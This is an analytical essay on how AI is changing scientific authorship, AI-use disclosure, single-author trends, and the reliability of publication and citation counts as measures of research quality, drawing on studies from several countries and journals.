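The Anthropic employee who set Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis chose a famous problem and provided, in Anthropic's words, "some encouraging prompts". This contributed little to the conception of the work and looks more like the general supervision that ICMJE puts in the acknowledgements. Anthropic credits the result to Claude, which seems right.

A person who does little of the work can still be a proper author. Contaldi (2026), a physicist at Imperial College London, had an AI agent collect the data, run the analysis and write the first draft of a study of arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and mathematics. He is the only named author, and the abstract opens with a description of the agent's role. Contaldi directed the work and can judge whether an analysis of submission counts makes sense, so he can credibly take responsibility for the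 paper.

A submission to SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference, is at the other end. Kretschmer, who served on the programme committee, reports in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that its authors admitted they had never read it. Language models had generated all of it, and the authors wanted to see whether it could get past human referees. They also planned to train their model on the referees' comments. Nobody can meaningfully approve a final version they haven't read. Authorship used to be harder to fake, and *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (Ma, 2026) describes it as having been a costly signal of seriousness.

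AI did most of the work for both Contaldi and the SODA paper, but the two cases differ in whether the researchers checked it. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that a responsible person who can't check a claim provides "a signature rather than a safeguard".

This is awkward for senior authors who can't explain the proofs in their own papers, a situation that was fairly common before AI. ICMJE says authors should know which co-author is responsible for which part and have confidence in that person's integrity, but it doesn't ask them to understand everything. A professor who gets a hard question about Lemma 4 can pass it on to the student who proved it.

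If an AI system proved Lemma 4, the professor can still ask the system about it, but can't tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, and has no co-author who can. That ignorance was tolerable in a team, but here it leaves nobody to answer for the paper. A formal proof would settle whether the lemma is true, but it wouldn't be much help to a reader who wants to know why the method works or whether it extends to another case. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention early proposals to test whether authors understand their papers well enough to defend them, though some honest professors would probably fail such tests.

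### Adding the machine or subtracting it

If bylines are for people who can answer for the work, AI's contribution has to be recorded elsewhere. One proposal is to credit AI systems by causal contribution, so that a model gets a share of the credit if the result wouldn't exist without it.

This is a good rule for deciding what to record. King wants AI systems that do science to come with complete provenance, so that others can trace their results. The rule is less convincing for credit, because Brandt's result wouldn't exist without her freezer either, and nobody thinks the freezer deserves recognition. People give credit partly to encourage similar work and partly to learn whom to trust in future. Claude doesn't need encouragement, but a record of which models produced which results would help people decide how far to trust each model.

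Scientists have a poor history of recording the tools they use. In a 2016 study of 90 biology articles, James Howison and Julia Bullard found that only 31% to 43% of software mentions came with a formal citation. This hurt the researchers who wrote the software, because hiring committees could see their papers and citations but not that their programs were widely used. AI companies don't depend on citations for income, so missing ones would hurt them less. But if a model makes a systematic error, readers still can't find the affected papers unless the authors recorded which model they used.

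In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026), a mathematician at Renmin University of China, proposes giving people no credit for any component of a paper that standard AI tools can reproduce, even if they did it by hand. They would still get credit for choosing the problem, making a decisive observation, creating concepts, organising a theory and taking responsibility for the mathematics.

Suppose Brandt spends three weeks writing a program to analyse growth curves, and a rival gets an equivalent program from a model over lunch. Under Guo's rule, neither gets credit for the program. This is hard on Brandt, but the big advantage is that evaluators apply the same baseline to every paper and don't need to know who used AI, so nobody gains by hiding their use of AI.

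The baseline is hard to set. Tools improve so quickly that work which counted when Brandt began her doctorate might no longer count by the time she finishes. The test can also be unfair, since a model may have read the published proof that it supposedly reproduces, and even just knowing that a theorem is true makes it easier to prove. A fair test would use a model that predates the result and give it only what the researcher had at the start, but few committees will go to that trouble.

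Guo's subtraction rule probably works best for hiring, because an employer wants to know what someone would add to the tools the institute already has, and the rule comes close to measuring that. It seems too harsh as a way to reward past work, because it makes the value of three weeks' work depend on what a software company releases in the meantime.

### Who discloses

All of these arrangements except Guo's depend on authors disclosing what AI did, and many don't. Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026), a blog post, summarises two research letters on manuscripts submitted to medical journals, in which between 3.3% and 5.7% of authors disclosed using AI. At the journals of the JAMA Network, the most common use they disclosed was correcting or polishing language (68%). The true rate of use is very likely higher. Disclosure policies may still help,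 since even fewer authors might disclose AI use without them. Measuring a policy's effect would require comparing similar journals with and without one.

Mathematicians seem to be more forthcoming. Over five days in September 2026, De Bie (2026), in *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, opened every new paper in two arXiv categories, classical analysis and representation theory:

| What the paper disclosed | Papers | Share |
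|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 85 | 56% |
| AI used for the mathematics | 53 | 35% |
| AI used only for language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5% |
| No AI used | 6 | 4% |

If the statements are accurate, at least 35% of the papers used AI for the mathematics. The share could be as high as 91%, because more than half the authors said nothing and may also have used it that way.

De Bie also wrote to the authors for each of the 152 papers, asking them to add a statement if they hadn't included one. He had received 33 replies, some generated by AI, when he published the count. Several authors promised to add a statement, and some refused to say which model they had used.

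A vague disclosure rule achieves little. SODA 2027 required disclosure, but Kretschmer reports that the rule had enough loopholes to be effectively useless. Authors who broke it rarely faced discipline, and only a few of those who tried to follow it gave enough detail to help a referee.

Authors have reasons not to disclose that they used AI. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite thirteen experiments in which participants trusted people who admitted to using AI less than people who didn't mention it. The experiments didn't test referees judging manuscripts, so the size of the penalty in science is unknown. But even a small penalty could be enough to discourage disclosure. Suppose that disclosing loses an author one acceptance in twenty, and that a finding of misconduct does as much damage as losing ten papers. An author who cares only about their career will then hide their use of AI whenever the chance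 of getting caught is below one in 200. Since detectors of AI-written text are unreliable, the chance may well be lower than that.

Most scientists aren't that calculating, which is a reason to make the statement compulsory. An author who doesn't disclose using AI can tell themselves that nobody asked. A compulsory statement would force them to lie to hide it, and some people who would stay silent won't lie. Springer told the editorial board of De Bie's journal that it would require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026, so the effect should soon be visible.

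Proposals also differ on what a statement should contain. De Bie wants authors to name the models, list the sections or lemmas they were used for, and declare any money or early access from AI companies. Guo wants a public statement to describe what the tools did without advertising a product, and would keep the technical details in a separate record when someone needs them to reproduce the work. De Bie's version is more useful to readers who want to know where to look for mistakes. A referee who reads "We used AI to find and prove Lemma 4" knows to check that lemma carefully, and the name of the model indicates what kind of mistake to expect.

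### More papers with one name

Because so many authors don't disclose their use of AI, researchers have looked for indirect evidence of it. One possible sign is a change in the share of papers with a single author, which fell for decades as science became more specialised. If AI systems can take over the coding, statistics and drafting that co-authors used to do, that share should partly recover.

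In *Return of the solo author*, Matsui (2026) used a database that includes 126 million peer-reviewed papers to test whether the decline in single-author papers changed after 2022. He compared the trend in each field before and after that year, and found that the decline had slowed, stopped or reversed in 23 of 26 fields. The exceptions were chemistry, physics and astronomy, and arts and humanities. The share of single-author papers was rising in only 11 fields, but when Matsui tried earlier dates as the turning point, he never found more than three fields where it was rising.

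The details are consistent with AI replacing co-authors. The change shows up among people who had never published alone. Those who went solo stayed close to their old subjects, but their papers covered a range about 23% narrower than the papers of people who kept collaborating. Solo work as a whole shifted towards computation. Chemists, who need other people in the laboratory, hardly changed.

None of this proves that AI was the cause. Large pandemic collaborations were ending at about the same time, and most papers published in early 2023 were written before ChatGPT existed. In journals that the database covered throughout, the decline slowed sharply but didn't reverse. Matsui also didn't measure the quality of the new single-author papers, and some may come from paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of fake or worthless papers.

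In arXiv data, the turning point came later. Alsudais (2026), in *Recent Reversal in Single-Authored Papers*, found that the share of single-author papers fell every year from 2015 to 2024, and fell faster in 2024 than in any of the three years before. It rose slightly in 2025 and then jumped, reaching 17.0% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 11.1% a year earlier. Alsudais didn't test what caused the reversal. But Contaldi, whose agent analysed some of the same records, found that single-author papers rose by 70% within a year in mathematics and in condensed-matter physics. There was no such shift in experimental particle physics, where running a collider takes a team.

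Perhaps chatbots only slowed the decline, and agents that can carry out a whole analysis reversed it. This would explain why the reversal came so late on arXiv, but not why Matsui found the largest rebound in preprints.

All three studies have a single author. Matsui disclosed using Claude to help with the code and the prose, while Contaldi's agent did most of the work. A hiring committee could once take a single-author paper as evidence that the applicant could handle every part of a project. Now it also has to find out what AI systems contributed, which the author may not have disclosed.

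## What publication and citation counts did to research before AI

A hiring committee that can't tell who did the work in a paper can still count papers. Suppose Brandt, a few years into her job, has published six papers with 59 citations in total. The committee can read those numbers in seconds, without knowing anything about soil. An *indicator* is a number like these, used in place of a direct judgement of research quality.

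In the decades before AI could write papers, universities and governments came to rely heavily on publication and citation counts. Some began tying money or jobs to a count on a known date, so it's possible to look at what researchers did next.

### From search tool to scorecard

Citation indexing began as a way to find documents. In *Citation Indexes for Science*, Garfield (1955) proposed an index to stop scientists from relying on papers that others had already discredited. He modeled it on Shepard's Citations, which American lawyers had used since 1873 to find later cases that referred to a precedent. With Garfield's index, a scientist could look up an old method and find every later paper that cited it, including any that had refuted it.

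Garfield also saw that the index could measure influence. As a trial, he checked more than 500 articles from one endocrinology journal and found 23 that cited a famous paper by Hans Selye on how the body adapts to stress. Several of these listed it as a reference but never mentioned it in the text, so citations were an imperfect sign of influence from the start. Garfield still thought an "impact factor" might reveal more about a scientist's work than a publication count would.

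The Science Citation Index appeared in the 1960s. In *I Had a Dream ... about Uncitedness*, published in The Scientist, Garfield recalls dreaming that scholars would routinely use it to avoid repeating errors. Universities found another use for it, and indicators became what *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (Seskir, 2026) describes as portable credentials, which people could read without being able to judge the work behind them.

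Two indicators became especially common. The *journal impact factor* is the average number of citations that a journal's recent papers receive in a year. If a journal published 40 papers in 2024 and 60 in 2025, and papers from 2026 cited them 250 times, its impact factor for 2026 is 250 / 100 = 2.5. But if one of those 100 papers received 150 of the citations, the other 99 averaged about one each. If Brandt published one of the 100 papers, a committee that judges it by the journal's 2.5 may mostly be giving Brandt credit for citations to someone else's paper.

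The *h-index* measures a person's research output. The physicist Jorge Hirsch defined it in 2005, in *An index to quantify an individual's scientific research output*, as the largest number *h* for which *h* of the person's papers have at least *h* citations each. Brandt's six papers have 30, 12, 7, 5, 4 and 1 citations. Her h-index is 4 because at least four of her papers have four or more citations, but fewer than five have five or more.

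Hirsch preferred the h-index to a citation total partly because a few highly cited papers can inflate a total. A thousand more citations to Brandt's best paper would leave her h-index at 4. But the h-index is easy to inflate through self-citation. Brandt needs only one more citation to her fifth paper to reach 5, and she can supply it herself in her next article.

### Why a rewarded number stops working

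*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure loses its value as a measure once people are rewarded for raising it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy in the 1970s.

Researchers can raise an indicator by doing better research or by doing something cheaper, such as splitting one study into three papers. The indicator tracks quality only while the cheaper route is costly or unrewarded. A researcher who cares only about their career will take it when

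R > C + pL

where *R* is the reward for the extra paper or citation, *C* is the cost of getting it without doing better research, *p* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is the loss that would follow.

Suppose Brandt could split her pesticide study in two with three weeks of extra writing. She has no reason to do so if nobody counts papers, and her readers are better off with one, but she will be tempted if a second paper is worth two months' salary. She has little to fear, because splitting a study breaks no clear rule. Abramo, D'Angelo and Grilli (2021), in *The effects of citation-based research evaluation schemes on self-citation behavior*, add the ethical sense of the scientific community to these considerations. Scruples also discourage researchers, and they probably explain why the damage is usually smaller than the formula suggests.

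Once enough researchers split their studies into several papers, those who refuse look unproductive. Even an evaluator who knows about the splitting can't tell from a low publication count whether a researcher did little work or refused to split it.

Padding becomes more attractive when *R* rises or *C* falls. Before AI, governments and universities mostly changed *R*, and the best evidence on Goodhart's law in science comes from three countries where they did.

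### Australia pays universities by the paper

In 1995 the Australian government added publications to the formula it used to distribute part of its research money among universities. Butler (2004), in *What Happens When Funding Is Linked to Publication Counts?*, calculates that by 2002 a refereed article brought a university A$3,307, whether it appeared in *Nature* or in a little-read journal.

Butler divided the journals in the Science Citation Index into quarters by how often researchers cited their papers. She then compared how Australian universities' share of the world's papers changed in two periods, before and after the government began collecting publication counts in 1993:

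| Journals | 1981–85 to 1988–92 | 1989–93 to 1996–2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Most cited quarter | −2% | +28% |
| Second quarter | −8% | +15% |
| Third quarter | +22% | +55% |
| Least cited quarter | −4% | +100% |

Australian hospitals and government laboratories, which the formula didn't cover, showed no similar turning point. Newly created universities accounted for less than a third of the growth, and staff numbers had risen no faster than before. This is fairly good evidence that the money increased the number of papers.

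Researchers disagree about whether Australia's funding formula made the country's papers worse. Butler reported in *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications* that Australia's citation impact fell from sixth among 11 OECD countries in 1988 to tenth by 1993. The formula can't have caused that fall, because it didn't include publications until 1995. Butler's broader explanation was a growing culture of evaluation, in which universities also used paper counts to distribute money internally.

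van den Besselaar, Heyman and Sandstrom (2017), in *Perverse effects of output-based research funding?*, repeated the analysis with longer data series and came to the opposite conclusion. They found that the quality of Australian research had risen after the change, and that if funding by output affects quality at all, the effect is positive.

Even Butler's figures can be read fairly optimistically. If a university published 100 papers in the top quarter of journals and 100 in the bottom quarter, and each group grew at her rates, it would now publish 128 in the top quarter and 200 in the bottom. Its average paper would be cited less, but it would publish more papers in top-quarter journals. The two sides disagree about whether the average fell at all. It seems safe to conclude that Australians published more, but not that the extra papers displaced better work.

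In 1999 the government proposed dropping the count because it had probably encouraged quantity at the expense of quality, but the universities objected and the government kept it. The formula nominally based 10% of the main research fund on publications, but more than half of the universities got a larger share of their allocation that way, and one got over 40%.

Spain paid researchers bonuses for articles in roughly the top third of journals, and output in indexed journals rose well above its earlier trend, as intended. A comparison of Norway's weighted publication counts with Australia's raw ones concluded that weighting papers by quality solves the problem, but *Counterintuitive effects of incentives?* argues that the comparison's own evidence contradicts this.

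### Cash for papers in China

Around 1990 the physics department at Nanjing University began paying its scientists $25 for each paper in the Web of Science, the database that grew out of Garfield's index. Nanjing soon published more of these papers than any other Chinese university, and others copied the scheme. *Publish or impoverish* (Quan, Chen and Shu, 2017) collected 168 such policies from 100 universities. Rewards for a single paper ranged from $30 to $165,000. The average for a paper in *Nature* or *Science* reached $43,783 in 2016, about five times the average Chinese professor's yearly earnings of $8,600.

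One professor at Heilongjiang University published 279 papers in a single crystallography journal and collected more than half of the rewards the university paid between 2004 and 2009. He did this by finding and reporting new crystal structures, and he had no financial reason to work on anything slower. As far as anyone has shown, the structures were real.

China's output in the Web of Science grew about 17-fold between 1995 and 2013, which Quan and colleagues take as a sign that the rewards for publishing worked. But research and development spending grew more than 30-fold over the same years, and they didn't test whether universities that paid more went on to publish more. They also found that corrections to papers by Chinese authors rose from 2 in 1996 to 1,234 in 2016, much faster than the number of papers, though honest authors may also publish corrections.

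Universities noticed that flat rates encouraged quantity. Zhejiang University offered $600 for a paper in the large, relatively unselective journal *PLOS One* in 2008 and nothing in 2015, while its payment for a *Nature* paper rose from $30,000 to $45,000. Many others began to pay according to a journal's impact factor or rank. Less prestigious universities had smaller budgets but paid more per paper, presumably because they needed papers more. By 2016 they offered an average of $1,661 for a *PLOS One* paper, compared with $401 at elite universities.

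In February 2020, China's education and science ministries told universities to stop paying for papers and to rely less on Web of Science counts in hiring and promotion. They wanted experts to judge a few representative works instead. The policy's effect is hard to isolate because the pandemic disrupted research everywhere at almost the same time.

### Italian professors cite themselves

Italy tied academic jobs to publication and citation counts. Under a 2010 reform, anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor first had to obtain a national habilitation. In the sciences, this required passing thresholds on two of three indicators: articles, citations and the h-index. The citation figures included candidates' citations of their own work. The thresholds were initially the median scores of people who already held the post. Candidates who passed them still had to convince a committee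 of five.

Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for gaming using a measure they call inwardness, the percentage of a country's citations that come from papers with an author in the same country. This picks up self-citation and citation clubs, whose members agree to cite each other. They compared Italy with the other members of the G10, a group of eleven rich countries.

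Between 2000 and 2008, Italy's inwardness rose by 1.8 percentage points, close to the group's average of 1.2. Between 2008 and 2016, it rose by 8.3 points. The average rise was 4.0 points, and the next highest was Germany's, at 5.5. Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 fields.

The increase seems to begin slightly before the rules did, but this is consistent with the rules causing it, because Baccini and colleagues assign each citation to the year of the cited paper. An Italian researcher who began citing their own recent work in 2012 would therefore raise the figures for 2009 and 2010. International collaboration can also raise inwardness, but Italy's collaboration showed no unusual change. A sudden turn to topics that mainly interest other Italians could also explain the increase, though it would be odd for that to happen in nearly every field at once.

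Abramo and colleagues followed more than 15,000 professors and found that self-citation rates rose by 9.5% on average, after controlling for factors such as how many earlier papers each professor could cite. The rise appeared in every discipline and rank and varied with how much the professor stood to gain. There were very few extreme cases. The researchers caution that a rise isn't proof of cheating, because professors who know that citations matter may just credit their own earlier work more carefully.

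*The false myth of the surge in Italian self-citations* (D'Antuono and Ciavarella, 2019) objects that the problem hardly affects leading scientists. Among 2,303 Italians on a list of the world's most cited researchers, only 2.1% had cited themselves at least as often as other people cited them, but that was nearly four times the share in any of the five other countries it examined. Leading scientists are also the wrong group to look at, since they would pass the thresholds anyway.

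Italy isn't unique. In *A global exploratory comparison of country self-citations 1996-2019*, Baccini and Petrovich (2023) found anomalous self-citation trends in 12 of 50 countries, including Indonesia, Russia and Egypt. All 12 had policies that directly or indirectly rewarded citations. This makes coincidence less likely, but other things were changing in these countries at the same time, and their research was often growing quickly.

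### Three attempts at reform

Researchers have complained about indicators for almost as long as committees have used them, and since 2012 they have organised for reform. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment (DORA), which grew out of a meeting of cell biologists that year, asks institutions not to judge individual papers or people by journal impact factors. The Leiden Manifesto, published in *Nature* in 2015 by five specialists in research metrics, accepts indicators but sets out ten principles for their use, including that they should support expert judgement rather than replace it. The Coalition for Advancing Research Assessment (CoARA) followed in 2022. Its several hundred member universities, funders and other organisations commit to basing assessment mainly on qualitative judgement and dropping inappropriate uses of the impact factor and the h-index.

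DORA's signatures are much easier to count than its effects on committees' decisions. Rewards based on journal rank became the dominant type of reward policy at Chinese universities from 2013, just as DORA called for an end to using journals as a proxy for quality. In 2019, Erin McKiernan and colleagues reported on promotion and tenure documents from American and Canadian universities. About 40% of the research-intensive universities mentioned the impact factor or something close to it. Of all the universities that mentioned it, research-intensive or not, 87% supported its use in at least one document, and none prohibited it.

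These findings predate CoARA, and written rules can change later or earlier than practice does. A committee that has promised to ignore the h-index may still look it up. Because committees deliberate in private, there is little direct evidence of whether they do.

The Italian case may count against the Leiden Manifesto's recommendation to use several indicators together, which is meant partly to make gaming harder. Baccini and colleagues point out that Italy used three indicators and a committee of experts, and researchers gamed them anyway. But Italy's version was rather weak, because researchers had to pass only two of the three thresholds, and a self-citation can raise both the citation count and the h-index.

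### The case for counting

Indicators survive partly because reading the work takes so long. An expert might need two days to read Brandt's six papers properly, and a committee with 200 applicants doesn't have 400 days. Counting publications also costs money, and Butler quotes a complaint from Central Queensland University that it spent more on collecting and verifying its publications than it earned from them.

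Counts can also protect candidates from evaluators' favouritism. One purpose of the Italian reform was to stop weak candidates from becoming professors. A committee will find it harder to appoint the chair's former student if the student falls below a published threshold, although it can still choose its favourite among those who pass.

The best evidence for this side comes from *Measuring Science* (Hager, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2024), which studies the introduction of the first citation database. For technical reasons, the database covered only certain journals and years, so other universities could see only some of a scientist's citations. If citations mattered only because they reflected good work, visible and invisible citations should have predicted careers equally well. Comparing the two allowed Hager and colleagues to isolate the effect of the metric itself.

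Visible citations helped match highly cited scientists with highly ranked departments. Scientists from minorities and "hidden stars" (highly cited scientists in lower-ranked departments) gained most. Without the database, professors at famous universities might never have heard of them. Citation counts also affected promotions and grants, apparently strengthening the Matthew effect, in which scientists who are already successful gain further advantages.

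The h-index also looked good in early tests. According to *The Rise and Rise of Citation Analysis*, it correlated positively with experts' evaluations of research. But these studies appeared within about two years of Hirsch's proposal, when hardly anyone had had time to be rewarded for a high h-index, so they are weak evidence of how the index will perform once careers depend on it.

### When the countable thing gets cheaper

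In Australia, China and Italy, the reward for higher publication or citation counts (*R*) rose while the effort needed to pad them (*C*) stayed about the same. Technology that writes papers reduces *C* without changing *R*. If the formula is roughly right, the results should be similar.

The count would probably rise within a few years, fastest where standards are lowest and among people who need it most, such as candidates just below a threshold. Most of the increase would come from ordinary researchers doing a little more of what is rewarded, so catching a few flagrant cheats wouldn't make the count reliable again. Institutions would probably respond with stricter counts, as the Chinese universities did when they replaced flat rates with journal rankings. Stricter counts might just redirect the padding, and researchers are already testing whether official journal lists attract AI-written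 submissions.

The analogy could be too optimistic. Padding used to require human labour, which limited it. The crystallographer at Heilongjiang had to find about one new structure a week for five years. FARS, the automated system that produced a paper every 2.3 hours, could write 279 papers in under four weeks. Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that counting papers makes sense only if results take a long time to produce and authors have checked them. An Australian academic who got an extra article out of old data in 1996 still more or less met both conditions, but an author using AI may meet neither.

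It could also be too pessimistic, because splitting a study or citing oneself adds nothing to knowledge, whereas an AI system may produce a correct and useful result. If AI makes good research easier to the same degree as bad research, a longer list of papers could mean more science, as van den Besselaar and colleagues think it did in Australia. Readers would then be better off, although the list would still be a poor guide to Brandt's abilities.

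AI might even remove the main excuse for counting publications and citations, which is that nobody has time to read the papers. If a system could reliably assess Brandt's six papers in a minute, the committee wouldn't need her h-index. But the system's score would also be an indicator, and Brandt could run each draft through the same system overnight, revising it until the score went up.

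## The paper as evidence of work once AI can write it

A committee that ignores Brandt's h-index and reads her papers still has to infer from their clarity and completeness that she did careful work. Publication counts relied on the same inference. *More Versus Better, Part III*, an essay in the management journal *Organization Science* by four of its editors, argues that counts were workable because a paper in a top journal took years, so the number "arguably tracked something real".

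### What makes a paper informative

A feature of a paper is a good quality signal when careful researchers can produce it more cheaply than careless ones, and the reward for it falls between the two costs. Suppose a publication is worth ten weeks of work to anyone. Brandt has done her experiments properly, so she can write a convincing paper in four weeks. A careless rival with patchy data would need fifteen weeks to produce something that looked as good. Brandt writes her paper and the rival doesn't bother, so an editor who sees a convincing paper can infer that a careful researcher wrote it. The condition is

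c₁ < R < c₂

where *c₁* is the careful researcher's cost, *c₂* is the careless one's and *R* is the reward. The economist Michael Spence analysed signals of this kind in 1973, with education as the main example.

Now suppose AI cuts the work to one week for Brandt and two for her rival. Brandt is still twice as fast, but both times are well below ten weeks, so both researchers write papers. If 30% of researchers are careful, a convincing paper has a 30% chance of coming from a careful one, the same chance the editor would have given it before reading.

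The editor could respond by asking for more ambitious papers. If a paper six times as ambitious takes six times as long, Brandt needs six weeks and her rival twelve, so the rival gives up again. But the referees now have six times as much to check. If AI then becomes ten times faster, only a paper more than fifty times as ambitious will deter the rival. Achim (2026) proves a more general version of this in *The Verification Bottleneck*. As papers become easier to produce, distinguishing careful researchers from careless ones eventually takes more reviewer time than any journal has, even if the editor makes the best possible decisions. The proof assumes that the speed of checking stays fixed, and Achim finds that faster checking or better early screening would help.

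Employers on Freelancer.com, where people bid for small programming jobs, have already lost a written signal. A proposal tailored to the job used to show that the applicant had thought about it. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, call this a mental proof, an observable act that certifies something about a person's mind. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that before language models, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored helped an applicant as much as bidding $26 less, when bids ranged from $30 to $250. After language models became common, employers valued tailoring much less, and it no longer predicted whether the person they hired would finish the job. In a simulation with no such signal, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

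In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the same platform when it introduced an AI writing tool. The correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52%. Employers relied more on applicants' work histories, which are harder to fake than letters but which newcomers don't have.

### More preprints and a reversed signal

The largest study of this change in science is *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025). They collected 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mainly social science and law).

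To detect AI use, they took abstracts from before 2023 and had the model GPT-3.5 rewrite them. This gave them typical word frequencies for human and AI-written abstracts, which they compared with the words in later abstracts. They counted an author as an adopter from the first abstract that looked sufficiently like AI writing, then compared adopters' monthly output with that of similar authors who hadn't adopted. They left out papers in core AI subjects, where output was growing quickly anyway. The increases in output were:

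| | arXiv | bioRxiv | SSRN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 36.2% | 52.9% | 59.8% |
| Authors with Asian names at institutions in Asia | 37.7% | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| Authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries | 23.7% | 40.0% | 46.2% |

Authors with Asian names gained more, which is consistent with AI mainly helping by making it easier to write in a second language. However, names are only a rough guide to who finds that difficult.

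Kusumegi and colleagues also looked at whether complex prose, with long sentences and words, was associated with good research. They measured quality by whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published the preprint by June 2024. More complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. They found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a leading machine-learning conference.

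Writing complex prose used to require some command of the subject, but a language model can now write it for any paper, which could explain why the link disappeared. It's less obvious why the link reversed. Perhaps authors who left more machine prose in their papers also took less care over everything else.

After adopting AI, authors cited 11.9% more books, and their references were on average about four and a half months more recent and slightly less cited. These changes are evidence against the fear that AI would lead everyone to cite the same famous papers.

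None of these comparisons establishes that AI caused the difference, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. They ran their detector only on abstracts, and it couldn't identify which co-author had used AI. An author who posts eight papers in a good year also has eight chances to set off the detector, so the supposed date of adoption will tend to fall in a productive period even if AI contributed nothing. The data end before the arrival of models that reason at length or carry out research as agents, so the increases in output are probably a poor guide to what AI does now.

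If prose no longer helps editors judge papers, they may rely more on authors' reputations and institutions, which Kusumegi and colleagues warn could cancel some of the benefit to outsiders. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which readers trust authors with high reputations, check those in the middle and ignore the rest. Brandt might therefore be ignored even if she had written the best paper of the year.

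### What one journal received

Unlike preprints, a journal's files show what editors thought of the papers they received. In *More Versus Better* (2026), Gartenberg, Hasan and two colleagues, all editors of *Organization Science*, examined all 6,957 first submissions to the journal between January 2021 and February 2026, along with 10,389 reviews.

Submissions were 42% higher between January 2024 and November 2025 than between January 2022 and November 2023. Because the earlier period includes ChatGPT's first year, this may understate the rise since its release. The number of abstracts with little or no AI writing fell, but the number of AI-assisted abstracts rose by more. Gartenberg and colleagues therefore attribute the growth mainly to AI. But the same pattern would appear if submissions had risen for another reason while existing authors switched to writing with AI.

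They scored each abstract with a commercial detector called Pangram, from 0% (human) to 100% (AI), and compared the scores with the journal's decisions after ChatGPT's release. In a desk rejection, an editor rejects the paper before any referee reads it. An invitation to revise and resubmit is the usual first step towards acceptance.

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions | Desk rejected | Invited to revise |
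|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The 3.2% is slightly too low. Of the 144 papers in that group that went to referees, the journal had rejected 83 and invited revisions of 15. That leaves 46 unaccounted for, presumably because many were still under review. If those did as well as the 98 with decisions, the rate would rise to nearly 5%, still far below the rate for papers with little AI writing.

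An abstract that sounded like AI had therefore become a sign of low quality in itself. It isn't clear that AI made the papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author that had higher and lower AI scores, AI use no longer had a statistically significant effect on the decision.

Thiel (2026), in *In defense of more and better AI*, complains that this result "could have been an alternative headline" but appears in a footnote. Thiel concludes that the effect comes entirely from who uses AI heavily. That goes a little far, because the comparison depends on authors who submitted several papers with different scores, and it could easily have missed a real effect. But Thiel is right that the result matters for policy, because if weak papers come from certain authors whether or not they use AI, banning AI would mostly slow those authors down.

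Thiel also questions the 30–70% group. An author might do all the thinking and let AI write up the argument, which could still produce a high score. Gartenberg and colleagues describe their cut-offs as judgement calls, although they say that other cut-offs give similar results.

Gartenberg and colleagues' claim that AI made the writing worse rests largely on a score called Flesch Reading Ease. The online appendix to *More Versus Better* gives the formula:

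206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

The average readability score, where higher means easier to read, fell by 1.28 standard deviations between January 2021 and January 2026. Thiel objects that the formula measures an Anglo-American taste for short sentences and common words, and has little to do with the quality of the ideas. Kusumegi and colleagues used the same formula with the sign reversed and treated complexity as a traditional mark of merit. Both studies found that AI-assisted abstracts were harder to read by this formula. It is much less clear that they were badly written, especially since the AI-written abstracts at *Organization Science* were also more specific and contained less hedging.

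AI didn't visibly help teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries, who might have needed it most. Their desk-rejection rate was about 32 percentage points higher than that of other teams, after allowing for readability and AI use, and heavier AI use did not narrow the gap. AI may have helped these researchers write more papers, as Kusumegi and colleagues found, without making it easier to get each one into this journal.

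More than 30% of the journal's reviews now show some AI use. Gartenberg and colleagues compared reviews of the same manuscript, allowing for each reviewer's habits, and found that AI-written reviews focused more on theory and less on data. They were also much harder to read, but had no detectable effect on whether the editor rejected the paper. Thiel takes this as a mild argument for a transparent AI reviewer, trained on the journal's own papers and able to distinguish unfamiliar prose from weak ideas. The argument is only mild because, as Gartenberg and colleagues suspect, editors may have ignored the AI-written reviews, in which case even useless reviews would have had no effect on decisions.

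Gartenberg and colleagues tested whether publication incentives drove the increase. In 2005 the University of Texas at Dallas began ranking business schools by their papers in 24 journals, including *Organization Science*. Some schools then published much more in those journals. The researchers matched 48 of these schools with 48 that had a similar earlier record but responded less to the ranking.

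After ChatGPT appeared, the schools that had responded to the list increased their submissions by about 0.1 papers a month more than the others, or slightly over one paper per school per year. All of the extra papers showed signs of AI writing. This fits Goodhart's law. But more than half of the extra papers had AI scores between 15% and 30%, and papers in that range did at least as well with editors as human-written ones. The heaviest AI users contributed little to the difference, and that contribution was not statistically significant once the study excluded schools in mainland China and Hong Kong. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the incentives produced more papers, but weaker evidence that those papers were bad.

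### Forty-five possible papers for $800 a month

Editors can't count on AI-written papers being worse than human ones for much longer. *ScientistTwo* (2026) describes an autonomous system whose manuscripts meet the acceptance standard of top AI conferences, though not their higher standard for highlighted papers. Bichler and Gopal (2026), in *Certification under Cheap Generation*, cite a twelve-week experiment in which 936 AI agents wrote 936 studies, complete with code and data. In blind comparisons, the agents' studies rated higher than recent human preprints for experimental rigour but lower for novelty and significance.

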